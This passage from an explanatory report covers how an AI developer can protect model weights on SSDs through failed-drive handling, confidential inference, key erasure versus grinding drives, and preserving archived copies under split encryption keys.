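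Contracts also need to cover failed drives. At a data centre run by another company, a local technician may replace an SSD and set the old one aside to return to the manufacturer. The developer should have its own locked bin on site and compare the drives in it with the repair records. It should also find out who the operator's subcontractors are, because Morgan Stanley's movers replaced a qualified recycler without telling the bank.

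A developer that can't get such terms can try to keep readable weights off the drives. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe confidential inference, which can protect a model while it runs on a service provider's hardware. The hardware isolates the model's memory and provides cryptographic proof of what software is running. The model's owner can check that proof before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

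Thiergart and colleagues would go further and decrypt the weights only inside the accelerator. The SSDs and the server's main memory would then hold only encrypted data, so a lost or stolen drive would be much less serious. Current products don't fully achieve this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Someone who has rented out a server, or who works where it is installed, is well placed to carry out such an attack.

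### Erasing the keys or destroying the drives

Key erasure is far faster than destruction. It typically takes a few seconds per drive, according to SNIA, and the company could send the command to all 12,500 servers at once. Grinding the drives would take weeks. Key erasure also lets the company reuse the SSDs.

The case against relying on it is weaker for most AI models than for weapons data, because model weights lose their value much sooner. Exceptions include a model trained on weapons data and one that could help someone make a biological weapon, if no public model has surpassed it.

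Key erasure is safer if the company's servers encrypt the weights before writing them to the SSDs and keep the keys elsewhere. If the SSDs encrypt their own contents, a bug in one drive model could affect all 125,000 drives. Encrypting on the servers also protects weights on drives that have failed.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. The 2024 framework already calls for 256-bit encryption at SL2, with the keys in a dedicated management system. At SL5, it adds an "irrecoverable key policy", under which nobody can retrieve a key by an alternative route. That would help with disposal by ruling out spare keys in backups.

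But encryption protects only the files that somebody encrypted. An engineer may have saved a decrypted copy of the weights while debugging, or a server may have written part of its memory to an SSD during a crash. If the server normally encrypts weights but not everything else on the drive, erasing the keys would leave that data readable. Grinding the SSD destroys the data whether or not anyone knew it was there, which is the best reason for an AI company to grind its drives.

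A reasonable policy would be to erase the encryption keys on every drive while it is still in the rack, then destroy all failed drives and every drive from servers that ran or evaluated secret models. The company could keep using SSDs from training servers if good records showed that they had held only encrypted pieces of a model, but it should destroy them rather than sell them when it no longer needs them. Without good records, it would be better to destroy all the drives at once, since the lost resale value is only about 1 percent of the cluster's cost.

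### Preserving some copies

A company may also have promised to keep its old models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it therefore needs to keep a small, known set of guarded copies and delete the rest.

The copies to keep take up little space. One LTO-9 tape cartridge could hold the 16-bit weights of several trillion-parameter models. Copies on three cartridges at separate sites would protect well against fire or a faulty tape. The retired cluster, by contrast, might have a copy on at least one SSD in each of its 12,500 servers.

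Preserved copies should have their own encryption key. If they share the cluster's key, the company could destroy the models it promised to keep when it erases that key to retire the hardware. A policy of making keys irrecoverable adds to this danger, because losing the key by accident would be just as final. One solution is to divide the key among five trusted people so that any three can reconstruct it. This would also prevent one person from opening the archive alone, consistent with the dual authorisation that Thiergart and colleagues require for important operations on weights.

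Before destroying the other copies of the weights, staff should read the preserved copies back in full and check that they match the original. They should also load one onto a working machine and run it, since the weights are of little use without their software and settings.

Tape formats become obsolete, so the company will have to copy its archive to new media every decade or so and destroy the old cartridges each time. It will also have to keep guarding the archive, because the EU code's security commitment covers a preserved model until the company publishes or deletes the weights, or until anyone can download a more capable model.
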